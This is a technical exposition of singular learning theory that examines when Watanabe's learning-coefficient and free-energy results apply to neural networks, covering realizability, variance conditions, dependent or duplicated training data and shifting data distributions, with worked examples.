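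The loss K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]² shows that the same distribution can give different results as an initialization and as a prior. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a network that starts at (a, b) with |a| > |b| ends on the a-axis at distance √(a² − b²) from the origin. If the starting point is uniform on the square, the chance of ending within 0.1 of the origin is about 3.5%, regardless of the amount of data. If the prior is uniform on the square, the posterior proportional to exp(−nK) puts about 42% of its mass in the square |a|, |b| < 0.1 for n = 1,000,000 examples. This share tends to 100% as n grows, because the origin has a larger multiplicity than the other minima.

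In the one-weight classifier, the posterior under a Gaussian prior of width 1 is concentrated near w = 11.4 with a million examples. Under gradient flow started near zero, w passes 11.4 at a time of about 90,000 and keeps increasing.

An initialization density can still serve as φ in V(ε), and λ then describes how likely a random draw is to be near-optimal before any training. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the geometry of the loss also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Lau and colleagues say that the learning coefficient's role in a network's preference for some solutions over others is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends to stochastic gradient descent.

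### Restricting the weights to a ball

Researchers who study trained networks often avoid the global questions by considering only a closed ball around the trained weights w*. (Estimators usually replace the ball with a Gaussian penalty centred at w*.) The ball is compact, and it is the set where the analytic function R² − |w − w*|² is nonnegative. Any continuous prior that is positive at w* is nearly constant on a small ball, so it does not affect λ. The ball's learning coefficient also stays the same under any smooth, invertible reparametrization. Lau and colleagues prove this by noting that such a change of variables multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights by reciprocal positive factors therefore leaves the local coefficient unchanged, although the volume at a given ε may change.

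Lau and colleagues assume that w* has the lowest L in the ball, that no other minimum in the ball has a smaller learning coefficient, and that the variance condition holds there. In the a²b² example, a ball of radius 0.6 around w* = (½, 0) contains the origin, so it gives m = 2, the value at the origin, instead of m = 1, the value at w*.

Stopping training while the loss is still falling violates the assumption that w* is a minimum. Suppose we train the one-weight classifier without weight decay and stop at w* = 7. Half of the ball around w* has a lower loss than w*, so the volume of weights in the ball with L(w) < L(w*) + ε tends to half the ball's volume as ε → 0, and its exponent is zero. Measuring the excess loss from the lowest-loss point in the ball, which lies on its edge, gives λ = 1 for any stopping point.

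The restriction also means giving up the comparison between solutions. The local free energy formula gives the posterior mass near w* only up to a constant factor, which includes the prior density at w*. Comparing two balls at a finite sample size requires both constants, and each ball's share of the total posterior mass also depends on every other region of weight space.

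## Checking whether the model can represent the data source

Practitioners choose the network, the range of its weights and the prior, so they can check the conditions on these directly. Relatively finite variance, the bound E[f²] ≤ c₀K on the log-likelihood ratio f, also depends on the data source, which nobody knows exactly. It requires that all best weights define the same distribution and that the mean of f, which is K, bound its mean square up to a constant factor. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) states that both requirements hold if the source is realizable or the model is regular. Neural networks are singular, so of these two conditions only realizability can guarantee relatively finite variance for them.

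### Why a realizable source satisfies the condition

If the best weights reproduce the source q, then p(x|w) = q(x)e^(−f). Probabilities sum to 1, so E[e^(−f)] = 1, and therefore

K(w) = E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1].

The expression f + e^(−f) − 1 is never negative and is close to f²/2 when f is small. The mean of f therefore behaves like a mean square, even though f takes both positive and negative values.

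Suppose f never exceeds M, which means that the model gives every example at least e^(−M) times its true probability. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that E[f²] is then at most 2e^M K. We can replace 2e^M with the much smaller constant c₀ = M²/(M − 1 + e^(−M)), because (t + e^(−t) − 1)/t² decreases as t grows. For M = 10, this reduces the constant from about 44,000 to about 11.

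When a model adds Gaussian noise to its output, f is unbounded, but Graziani finds that E[f²] = K(2 + K). So c₀ can be 2 plus the largest value of K on W.

### Why the proof does not cover text and images

If no weights reproduce the source, E[e^(−f)] is the average of p(x|w)/p(x|w₀) under q, which need not equal 1. Positive and negative values of f can then cancel, so K can be much smaller than E[f²].

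Nobody has shown that a network can reproduce the distribution of natural text or images exactly, and counting dimensions suggests that it can't. Specifying a distribution over sequences of 2,048 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary takes about 10^9,600 numbers. The set of distributions that a network with a few billion weights can represent has zero volume in that space. A network usually can't even represent a mixture of two distributions that it can represent individually.

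An unrealizable source may still satisfy the condition. Lau and colleagues write that for real data it is "unclear how reasonable" this assumption is.

### Two best distributions

Suppose the source is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is N(w, 1), with w in [−2, −1] or [1, 2]. The excess loss is K(w) = (w² − 1)/2, so the best weights are −1 and 1, and they define different distributions. With w₀ = 1, the log-likelihood ratio at w = −1 is f = 2x. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is 4, so no c₀ > 0 satisfies E[f] ≥ c₀E[f²].

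If S is the sum of the n examples, then nLₙ(−1) − nLₙ(1) = 2S. The weight with the same sign as S fits the data better, by |S| more than the average of the two. With a uniform prior,

Fₙ = ½n[Lₙ(1) + Lₙ(−1)] − |S| + log n + a bounded remainder.

The mean of |S| is √(2n/π), which is about 80 at n = 10,000, whereas log n is 9.2. The coefficient of log n is 1 because both best weights lie on the boundary of W, which Watanabe's conditions exclude. But the |S| term also appears when the best weights are in the interior.

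Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive the general formula for finitely many best distributions, assuming that the variance condition holds around each one separately:

E[Fₙ] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the local values, weighted by the probability that each distribution fits the data best. The constant μ is the mean of the largest of several correlated Gaussian variables, one for each best distribution. For two distributions, μ = √(V/(2π)), where V is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between them. In the example V = 4, so μ√n = √(2n/π), as before.

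They tested the formula on a single sigmoid unit, σ(ax + b), fitted to a trapezoid-shaped function that is symmetric about zero. Changing the sign of a reflects the unit, so it has two best settings, a = ±5.13 with b = 7.71. For 100 to 600 examples, averaged over at least 10,000 data sets per sample size, the gap between the measured free energy and the formula stayed about constant, as the O(1) remainder requires. (The prior printed for a covers only 0 to 20, which excludes the second optimum. This is presumably a misprint.)

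If the generalization loss has an asymptotic expansion, its average is L(w₀) − μ/(2√n), which is lower than the loss of any single setting of the weights. In the two-interval example, the gain comes from data sets in which S is close to zero, so that the posterior mixes the two distributions. An even mixture of N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) has a loss 0.37 lower than either component. At n = 10,000, |S| is below 2 in only about 1.6% of data sets, but these lower the average loss by 0.004, which is forty times λ/n. For almost all other data sets, the posterior concentrates on one distribution and λ/n is accurate. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the lower average loss to the posterior's ability to select the best distribution nearest to the data, but that cannot explain this example, because both distributions have the same loss on new data.

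Symmetry can produce exact ties for the best function in practice. Suppose an image data set contains every picture and its mirror image equally often, and the network is fully connected. Rearranging the input weights turns any function the network can represent into its mirrored version, which has the same loss. There are therefore at least two best functions, unless the best one treats mirrored images alike. A tie can also involve infinitely many distributions, which the formula does not cover. For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs might be trained to copy its input. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and equal variance, projecting onto any line through the origin is equally good.

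Near ties are probably more common than exact ones. If the true mean in the two-interval example is 0.005 instead of 0, w = 1 is the only best weight and the condition holds. But K(−1) is only 0.01, so c₀ must be at least 400. The advantage of w = 1 exceeds the random fluctuations only when n is well above 4/0.01² = 40,000. At 10,000 examples, w = −1 fits better in about 31% of data sets.

### A unique best distribution is not enough

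*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives an example in which only the mean-square bound fails. The data are points (x, y) from a standard normal distribution in the plane. The model is a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from this centre to the origin, the true centre, is 1 + a⁴, so a = 0 is the only best weight and K = a⁴/2. But f is close to −ax for small a, so its mean square is about a², and the ratio E[f²]/K grows like 2/a² as a approaches 0.

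The volume law gives λ = 1/4, which would predict an average excess loss of 1/(4n). Watanabe shows that the average loss instead differs from L(w₀) by a multiple of n^(−2/3), though the constant he prints is too large by a factor of 2^(4/3). The free energy gains a term of about −0.49n^(1/3). At 10,000 examples this term is −10.7, while λ log n is 2.3.

The example fails because the curve of possible centres bends around the true centre. Near a = 0, the curve follows the circle of radius 1 around the true centre so closely that moving along it changes the distribution much faster than it changes the loss.

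### Why convexity would help

A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For regression, convexity rules out both kinds of failure. Let r be the network's output, r₀ the true function and r* the best function the network can represent. Let the noise ξ have variance 1, and write h = r − r*. Then

K = ½E[h²] + E[h(r* − r₀)].

If the set is convex, it also contains r* + th for every t between 0 and 1. The excess loss of that function is ½t²E[h²] + tE[h(r* − r₀)], which would be negative for small t if E[h(r* − r₀)] were negative. So E[h(r* − r₀)] ≥ 0, and K ≥ ½E[h²]. Two best functions therefore have to agree. The log-likelihood ratio is f = h(½h + r* − r₀ − ξ). If |½h + r* − r₀| ≤ B, then

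E[f²] ≤ (1 + B²)E[h²] ≤ 2(1 + B²)K.

This holds for any bounded true function, whether or not the network can represent it.

A similar argument works for other likelihoods if the set of distributions is convex. Then E[e^(−f)] ≤ 1, and the proof for realizable sources still works with this inequality in place of the equality. Learning theorists call the mean-square bound a Bernstein condition and use it to prove fast learning rates. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (2015) shows that, for bounded losses, the Bernstein condition is equivalent to a "central condition", which generalizes E[e^(−f)] ≤ 1 and can also be interpreted in terms of convexity.

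The functions that a network of fixed size can represent do not form a convex set. For example, the average of relu(x) and relu(x − 1) has two kinks, but a single ReLU unit can produce only one. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the set is never convex for a fixed architecture, except possibly when the activation is a polynomial. For ReLU and the sigmoid, they also prove that, for any distance r, the functions within r of the set do not form a convex set. They point out that a target may then have no unique best approximation.

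Without convexity the proof fails, but the condition may still hold for a particular source.

### Failures are exceptional when examples are finite in number

Suppose a model has finitely many possible examples, as language models do, W is compact, and every p(x|w) is positive and continuous in w. Then the condition fails only for a set of sources with zero volume. To see why, let ℓ(q) be the smallest average loss that any weights achieve on the source q. For fixed weights the average loss is linear in q, so ℓ is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. By Alexandrov's theorem, ℓ then has a second-order expansion at almost every q.

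If ℓ has such an expansion at q, then for nearby sources q′ it is at least its linear approximation minus C|q′ − q|², for some constant C. The loss of any weights w on q′ is at least ℓ(q′). Combining the two inequalities gives

K(w) ≥ −Σ (q′(x) − q(x)) f(x, w) − C|q′ − q|².

Let f̄ be the unweighted average of f over all possible examples, and choose q′ − q = −t(f − f̄) with a small t. The right side is then at least ½t Σ(f − f̄)². Since p(·|w) and p(·|w₀) both sum to 1, the largest |f| is at most twice the largest |f − f̄|. So K bounds the mean square of f, and the condition holds.

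In this sense, almost every source is unrealizable but still satisfies the condition. Both failures above occur at irregular points of ℓ. In the two-interval example, ℓ has a kink where the true mean is zero. In Watanabe's example, shifting the true centre sideways by ε changes ℓ by a multiple of |ε|^(4/3), so the second derivative of ℓ is infinite at ε = 0.

The argument gives no bound on c₀, which can be so large that the formulas become accurate only at sample sizes far larger than any real one. A real source is also not a random draw from the space of distributions, and a mirrored data set has the kind of symmetry that produces ties.

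### What can be checked on a trained network

The source achieves the lowest possible average loss, so if another predictor has a reliably lower loss than the trained network on fresh data, the trained weights do not reproduce the source. Other weights might still reproduce it. No test on a finite sample can confirm that the source is realizable.

To look for near ties, we can train the network from two random starts and compute the log-likelihood ratio between the results on fresh examples. Suppose its mean is 0.001 and its mean square is 0.04. If the better network is optimal, c₀ is at least 0.04/0.001 = 40. The difference in loss outweighs the fluctuations only above about 0.04/0.001² = 40,000 examples. Neither network is likely to be exactly optimal, though, so this is only a rough indication of c₀. The test also can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference.

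Another diagnostic is the functional variance, the sum over training examples of the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w). Under Watanabe's conditions, its average over data sets converges to a constant as n grows, but in his example it grows like n^(1/3). In the two-interval example the average is √(2n/π), but nearly all of it comes from the same rare data sets with S near zero. A single training run would probably miss this growth, as would a sampler that stays near one solution.

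One can also create a realizable source by sampling text from a language model with its usual context length and unaltered probabilities, since the same architecture can represent that source. Comparing measurements on this text and on natural text would show whether they depend on realizability, although other differences between the two sources could also affect them.

### What applied papers assume

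In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested their estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They used a known network as the true one, so the source was realizable by construction, and the accuracy they report doesn't automatically carry over to natural data. Lau and colleagues note that their synthetic experiments satisfy the condition for the same reason. They also restrict the weights to a ball around a solution, which rules out ties with distant solutions, but a failure like the one in Watanabe's plane example can occur inside any ball, however small.

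Urdshals and colleagues list relatively finite variance among their assumptions, and their main theorem, on how compactly a model can encode data, covers only realizable sources. Their experiments use Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on natural text. Kurumadani assumes a realizable source from the start. *Math for AI safety* calls relatively finite variance "a mild variance bound". That is fair for synthetic data and for most sources, measured by volume, but nobody has verified the condition for natural text or images.

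## Checking whether the training examples are independent

Watanabe's theorems assume that the examples X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from q, but they don't specify what counts as one example. For an image classifier, the natural unit is a labelled image. For text, it could be a token, a context (the fixed-length stretch of tokens that a language model processes at once), a document or a group of related documents. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, and Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. They therefore treat each context as a single example.

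### Contexts as the unit

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses the same unit. It defines the training loss on contexts drawn independently from a large corpus, and describes a transformer as a model of the distribution of whole contexts, given their first token. The model's probability for a context is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the dependence between tokens is part of what the model has to learn. *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) similarly assumes that the variables within a sample may depend on one another but the samples are independent.

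If a context has M tokens, its excess loss is a sum over positions,

K(w) = K₂(w) + … + K_M(w),

where K_t is the average excess loss in predicting token t. Training code usually reports the mean per token instead. By the comparison rule, both versions have the same λ and m.

However, the context length can change λ. Suppose each token depends only on the token two places earlier, through one weight. Contexts of two tokens contain no information about this weight, so K = 0 and λ = 0. Contexts of three tokens give λ = 1/2 if K is quadratic near the best weight. If the source is realizable, every K_t is non-negative, so lengthening the contexts cannot lower λ.

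A million contexts of 1,024 tokens contain about a billion tokens. The theorem applies with n equal to the number of contexts, so log n is 13.8. Counting tokens instead would make log n 20.7 and add λ log 1,024 ≈ 6.9λ to the λ log n term. This amount stays fixed as the number of contexts grows, so it belongs to the remainder, and λ is the same under both counts.

Whether n counts contexts or tokens does affect how researchers sample from the posterior. Watanabe's estimator of the free energy, WBIC, averages the training loss over a tempered posterior with β = 1/log n, which is 0.072 if n counts contexts and 0.048 if it counts tokens. In both cases β multiplies the log-likelihood of the whole data set, so counting tokens raises the temperature by a factor of 1.5. If M stays fixed as the data grow, the ratio of the two temperatures tends to 1, and both estimates tend to the same λ.

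Mixing tokens and contexts has a larger effect. With 1,024-token contexts, multiplying the mean loss per token by the number of contexts makes the log-likelihood 1,024 times too small, as if there were fewer than a thousand contexts. Urdshals and colleagues sample with nβ = 30 and contexts of 2,048 tokens. If the loss is a mean per token, as in their definition, the sampler uses the log-likelihood of only 30 tokens, about 1.5% of one context.

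Whether the number of documents or the number of tokens better describes learning at a finite sample size depends on how much information each additional token adds about the weights. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reports training one-block transformers on synthetic documents of 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The documents came from a topic model, in which each document mixes several word distributions. The learning curves for the three lengths coincided when plotted against the number of tokens per parameter of the data source, so tokens were the better count in this experiment. In a topic model, tokens are independent once the document's mixture is fixed, so this result may not carry over to natural text.

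### Windows, documents and shared sources

Treating contexts as examples helps only if the contexts are independent. Suppose a data loader cuts contexts of 1,024 tokens that start every 256 tokens. Each token then appears in four contexts, and its log-probability enters the likelihood four times, although with different amounts of preceding text. Counting contexts as examples overstates the amount of data by a factor of about four.

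Windows drawn at random with replacement from a fixed corpus are exactly independent, but q is then the distribution of windows in that corpus. The theorems therefore describe the error on further windows from the same corpus, including ones already used in training. They don't cover the error on new documents unless the corpus consists of independent draws from some larger source.

Windows that don't overlap can still be dependent if they come from the same document, or from several articles based on one press release. For example, suppose the model is N(w, 1), the true mean is 0, and the n examples come in groups of J, with correlation ρ within a group and independence between groups. The posterior mean then has variance [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/n, and the expected excess loss on one new example is half of that. With J = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this loss is 1.9 times the λ/n that the theorem would give for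 independent examples. Near-duplicates have ρ close to 1, and at ρ = 0.9 the factor is 9.1.

Treating each group as one example makes the theorem apply again. The model assigns the group the product of its members' probabilities, so the group's excess loss is JK, and λ and m don't change. The source is now unrealizable, because the model treats the members as independent, but the variance condition carries over. If E[f²] ≤ c₀K for a single context, then

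E[(f₁ + … + f_J)²] ≤ J²E[f²] ≤ (Jc₀)(JK).

The free energy formula therefore holds with the number of groups, n/J, as the sample size. The λ/n law also holds with this sample size, but for the error in predicting a whole new group jointly. In the Gaussian example that error is J/(2n) for every ρ, while the error on a single new example depends on ρ.

For a real corpus, the difficulty is to identify the groups. Web pages quote and copy one another, so one group may contain a large fraction of the corpus. (Documents can also be independent but come from different distributions, such as news from successive years, which violates a different condition.)

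### Exact duplicates act as a temperature

Suppose a corpus contains r copies of each of n independent examples. The likelihood is the product of p(Xᵢ|w)^r, so the posterior is exactly the tempered posterior for the n distinct examples with β = r. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the average excess generalization loss for any fixed β > 0:

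E[Gₙ] − L(w₀) = (1/n) ((λ − ν)/β + ν) + o(1/n).

He states this for independent examples, under conditions like those listed earlier with s ≥ 8. The singular fluctuation ν is the limit of β/2 times the average functional variance (defined in the previous section). Unlike λ, ν can depend on β. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) describes ν as governing the leading-order fluctuation of the log-likelihood under the posterior.

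Setting β = r and subtracting λ/n, the error without copies, gives the effect of duplication:

(1/n)(1 − 1/r)(ν(r) − λ).

Duplication leaves the error unchanged to order 1/n only if ν(r) = λ. Regular models with a realizable source meet this condition because, as Watanabe notes, they have λ = ν = d/2. The network abx with a true output of zero also meets it in the limit, because the product ab then behaves like a single regular weight apart from a slowly varying logarithm. Even when the error doesn't change, λ/n is correct only if n counts distinct examples. Counting all rn examples, including duplicates, makes the estimate r times too small.

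The Gaussian model N(w, 1) shows how misspecification alters the result. If the data have mean 0 and variance s, the posterior-averaged prediction is a normal distribution centred at the sample mean, with variance 1 + 1/(rn). Its excess loss is, to order 1/n,

(1/n) [s/2 + (1 − s)/(2r)].

This agrees with Watanabe's formula with λ = 1/2 and ν = s/2. If s is larger than 1, the posterior is already too narrow, and copies narrow it further. If s is smaller than 1, the posterior is too wide, and copies reduce the error. (For regular unrealizable models in general, the 2010 paper prints a value of ν that is twice what its own definition gives. The 2022 paper cited below has the correct factor of ½.)

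Duplication can also raise the error when the model is singular and the source is realizable. Suppose the model's output is w³x, the true output is zero, the noise has variance 1, E[x²] = 1 and the prior on w is uniform on [−1, 1]. Then K = w⁶/2 and λ = 1/6. The uniform prior on w gives the slope w³ a density that peaks at zero, so it puts extra weight near the true function. Copying the data strengthens the likelihood relative to this peak, and as the number of copies r grows, the error approaches that of maximum likelihood, 1/(2n), where n is the number of distinct examples. The table gives the excess loss in units of 1/n. The entry for w³x with ten copies comes from numerical integration.

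| Model and source | No duplicates | 10 copies of each | Limit of many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(w, 1), source variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| N(w, 1), source variance 4 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| N(w, 1), source variance 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| w³x, true output zero | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Watanabe writes that λ and ν remain unknown constants for sources that are both singular and unrealizable. We therefore can't say in advance whether duplicating examples raises or lowers the Bayesian error of a network trained on natural data.

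Duplication affects the free energy through its remainder. For N(w, 1) with a true mean of 0 and a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the average of Fₙ minus the loss of the best weight is about

½ log(rn) − 0.23 − r/2.

The last term arises because the posterior fits the same noise r times. With a million distinct examples and no copies, the total penalty for including an unneeded weight is 6.2. With 20 copies of each, the coefficient of log n is still 1/2, but the total is −1.8, so a comparison of free energies would on average favour the unneeded weight.

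Copies also bias leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a posterior based on all the others. Watanabe's argument that this estimates the generalization loss relies on independence. If an example has copies in the training data, the posterior still depends on it after one copy is left out. In the Gaussian model with s = 1, the true excess loss is 1/(2n) for every r, but the estimate is (1/r − 1/2)/n on average, which is correct for r = 1, zero for r = 2 and negative for larger r. A test set that shares documents with the training data has the same problem.

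In real corpora, the number of copies r varies between examples. If r is unrelated to the content, the error of the Gaussian model with s = 1 is multiplied by E[r²]/E[r]², relative to having each distinct example once. If 99% of examples occur once and 1% occur 100 times, this factor is 25.5, although the copies only about double the size of the corpus. If r depends on the content, duplication also changes the best weights. Some repetition is consistent with independence, because independent draws of short texts will often be identical.

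### Copies in the corpus and repeated passes

After ten passes over a million contexts, n is still one million. The training loss Lₙ is the same function of the weights on every pass, so extra passes only give the optimizer more steps on it. Likewise, the factor that multiplies the loss sets a sampler's temperature, regardless of the number of passes. A learner would reach β = 10 only if it multiplied its posterior by the likelihood again on each of the ten passes.

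If every training example is repeated r times, gradient descent on the full data set takes the same path, because the mean loss and its gradient are unchanged. The posterior does change, because it depends on the sum of the losses. A result about duplication and Bayesian error therefore doesn't transfer to an optimizer without further argument. Repeating some examples more than others changes both the path and the posterior, since it changes how much each example counts in the mean loss.

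### Exchangeable data

A sequence of examples is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its probability. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, starts from this assumption, which is weaker than independence. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution q were drawn at random and every example were then drawn independently from q. Watanabe argues that anyone who writes down a prior and a product likelihood has already assumed exchangeability, and would contradict themselves by denying that such a q exists.

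The ordinary central limit theorem still applies here, but conditionally on q. The same holds for the rest of the theory, so λ, m and the best weights all depend on which q was drawn. For Graziani's network b(ax)², λ is 1/4 if the true output is zero and 1/2 if it is x²/2. If a coin toss decides between these two sources, the coefficient of log n in the free energy is 1/4 for some data sets and 1/2 for others.

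Watanabe's argument shows what a modeller has assumed, but it doesn't establish that a corpus is exchangeable. Shuffling the documents makes their order exchangeable, but it doesn't make the documents independent. For example, if every document occurs twice, the shuffled corpus still contains exactly two copies of each. De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to the shuffled corpus, because it requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely.

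The 2022 paper also covers regression with fixed inputs, where only the outputs are independent. WAIC, which adds the functional variance divided by n to the training loss, still estimates the error at those inputs, but leave-one-out cross-validation does not. For time series and other dependent data, Watanabe says evaluation methods are "not yet fully constructed".

### Markov and hidden Markov sources

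If the data are one long dependent sequence, the resolution of K still works, but the proof needs new arguments to show that the average Kₙ converges to K and that the rescaled fluctuation ξₙ converges to a Gaussian function.

The simplest case is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the two weights are the probability that B follows A and the probability that A follows B. Each token then has its own coin, which is tossed independently each time the token occurs to choose the next one. The free energy therefore splits into two coin-tossing problems, which contribute ½ log n_A and ½ log n_B, where n_A and n_B count the transitions out of each token. If both tokens keep occurring at fixed frequencies, these add up to log n plus a bounded remainder, where n is the number of tokens. So λ = 1, as for two independent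 regular weights.

This argument extends to other sequence models if the source is realizable. At the true weights, the derivative of the log-probability of the next token has mean zero given all previous tokens. A central limit theorem for such sequences, called martingale differences, then replaces the one for independent data, provided that the average conditional variance converges. If the source is unrealizable, the derivative has mean zero only on average over the whole sequence. Successive terms can then be correlated, and the proof needs a mixing condition, meaning that the dependence between distant parts of the sequence decays fast enough.

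λ also depends on whether the source is ergodic, meaning that long-run averages along one sequence equal averages over the source. Suppose a source chooses one of two coins at the start and tosses it forever, and the model has one weight for each coin. A single sequence contains data about only one coin, so the free energy grows like ½ log n and the error on the other coin never shrinks. If the data instead consist of many sequences that each choose a coin independently, the coefficient of log n is 1. In text data, separate documents play the role of these independent sequences.

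Most published results for dependent data do not establish a learning coefficient. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) proves that the posterior is consistent for samples from an ergodic Markov chain, replacing independence with a law of large numbers that holds for all weights at once. Consistency does not require a central limit theorem, but it gives no rate of convergence. *Learning from dependent observations* (2007) proves that no learning method is consistent for every stationary ergodic process with inputs and outputs in [0, 1]. This result concerns learners that must approximate arbitrary functions, and it does not contradict consistency for a model of fixed size. It does show that ergodicity alone cannot guarantee a common rate of convergence.

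In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state follows a Markov chain and each observation depends only on the current state. *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models* (2012) shows that the posterior concentrates at the rate 1/√n for n observations, up to a logarithmic factor. This rate is for a distance between the distributions of a few consecutive observations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the chain's ergodicity coefficient, which measures how quickly the influence of past states fades. Stricter assumptions on the prior remove that factor. The result doesn't include a limiting Gaussian function, so it doesn't give λ.

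*Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2016) studies models with more hidden states than the source, which makes them singular. If all of the source's transition probabilities are positive, which ensures that the chain mixes, and the prior meets certain conditions, the posterior empties the extra states as n grows. The result shows which solution the posterior selects, but again gives no free energy formula.

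*Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2003) uses algebraic geometry to derive the asymptotic order of the average free energy. If each example is a separate sequence of fixed length, the dependence lies within the examples, so the ordinary central limit theorem suffices. The same reasoning justifies treating each context as one example for a transformer. *On WAIC for Dependent Data* (2026) proposes a covariance correction to WAIC, which matters for estimating prediction error but not for λ.

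### Does any result cover transformers trained on text?

If contexts are drawn independently, Watanabe's theorem can apply to a transformer with analytic activations, a compact parameter space and a suitable prior, as long as the variance condition holds. Urdshals and colleagues consider independent draws a reasonable assumption for some pretraining pipelines, which feed in chunks as separate examples, but they acknowledge that internet text is not generated that way.

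None of the results for dependent sequences gives the λ log n formula for a transformer trained on one continuous stream of text. A proof would need a central limit theorem for ξₙ that holds uniformly over the resolved coordinates, for dependent data whose true distribution the model cannot represent exactly. Urdshals and colleagues note that extensions to Markov processes usually assume some form of ergodicity, which natural language probably violates. *Math for AI safety*, from September 2026, still states the free energy theorem for independent samples.

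Treating contexts as examples also limits what λ describes. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework doesn't explain gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and is too weak to describe a model's ability to produce long answers to a prompt. They think it plausible that these complications don't affect the loss or the local learning coefficient to leading order, but call this an open theoretical and empirical question.

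## Checking whether the data distribution stays fixed during training

Watanabe's theorems assume that every example comes from the same distribution q. Developers often break this assumption, for example by ordering the data from easy to hard, changing the mixture of sources partway through, or fine-tuning a finished model on a new task. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, so the distribution changes when its behaviour does. The distribution can change in any of these ways even when the examples are independent of one another.

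### The posterior ignores order, and gradient descent does not

The likelihood is a product with one factor per example, so the posterior doesn't depend on the order in which the examples arrive. Suppose the model is N(w, 1) with a broad prior, and the data are 1,000 examples with mean 0 and 1,000 with mean 1. Whichever group comes first, the posterior is centred near 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.022.

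Gradient descent on the loss ½(x − w)² with step size 0.01 moves w 1% of the way toward each new example. After one pass through the data, w is near 1, give or take 0.07. It ends near 0 if we reverse the order and near 0.5 if we shuffle the data. The order matters because the constant step size gives an example seen k steps ago a weight of only 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ. With step size 1/t at example t, w would be the running mean and would end at about 0.5 in any order.

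The free energy doesn't depend on the order either, but the individual prediction losses that add up to it do. The best single weight, 0.5, has a loss 1/8 higher per example than the correct mean, or 250 higher in total. On shuffled data, a Bayesian learner that predicts each example before seeing it has an excess loss of about 1/8 per example throughout. On the ordered data, its excess loss is almost zero for the first 1,000 examples, jumps to 1/2 at the switch, and falls to 1/8 by the end, again adding up to about 250.

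### Mixtures and curricula

If example i comes from its own distribution qᵢ, the expected training loss at w is the average of the losses on q₁, …, qₙ, which equals the loss on their mixture in the proportions used so far. In the theory, K, W₀ and λ therefore all refer to this mixture. The mixture may be unrealizable, as in the example with means 0 and 1, so the variance condition needs a separate check.

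For a limit as n grows, the proportions have to settle. Suppose a share πₙ of the first n examples comes from source B and the rest from source A, and πₙ tends to π, strictly between 0 and 1. Replacing π by πₙ changes nK(w) by n(πₙ − π)D(w), where D is the difference between the mean log-likelihood ratios on B and A. If the variance condition holds for the limiting mixture, then |D| ≤ C√K for some constant C, and

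n|πₙ − π| · C√K ≤ nK/4 + C²n(πₙ − π)².

If πₙ − π shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, the last term stays bounded, so λ and m are unaffected. The shares in independent draws from the mixture also fluctuate by about 1/√n. Slower convergence adds a term that can be much larger than λ log n. In the Gaussian example, if πₙ − π = n^(−1/4), the free energy at a million examples contains a term of −500, while ½ log n is 6.9.

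If the stages alternate between A and B and each is twice as long as the one before, the share of B keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, so there is no limiting K and no single λ.

A curriculum that ends does have a limit, but reaching it can take a long time. Suppose the first 1,000 examples have mean 0 and all later ones have mean 1. After n examples, the early ones still lower the posterior mean by 1000/n, which adds ½(1000/n)² to the loss on new data. This extra loss falls below λ/n = 1/(2n) only after a million examples, the square of the length of the first stage.

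Even when the proportions are exact, the λ/n law can fail. If exactly half of the n examples have mean 0 and half have mean 1, the average excess loss on a fresh draw from the mixture is 0.375/n. For independent draws from the mixture it is 0.5/n, which matches λ = 1/2. Fixing the proportions removes some of the randomness that the theorem accounts for in the sample mean, but it doesn't change λ.

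Watanabe notes that λ depends on the true distribution, so changing the mixture of data sources can change λ. For Graziani's network b(ax)², suppose the true output is zero on source A and x² on source B. Any positive share π of B raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2. However, a small share is distinguishable from zero only when n is well above 1/π². If 0.1% of the data comes from B, the network therefore behaves as if λ were 1/4 until n is well beyond a million.

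### Test data from another distribution

The λ/n law also assumes that new examples come from the training distribution. In his 2022 review, Watanabe makes this assumption and refers to separate work for the case where new examples come from a different distribution. The most studied case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of outputs for a given input stays the same.

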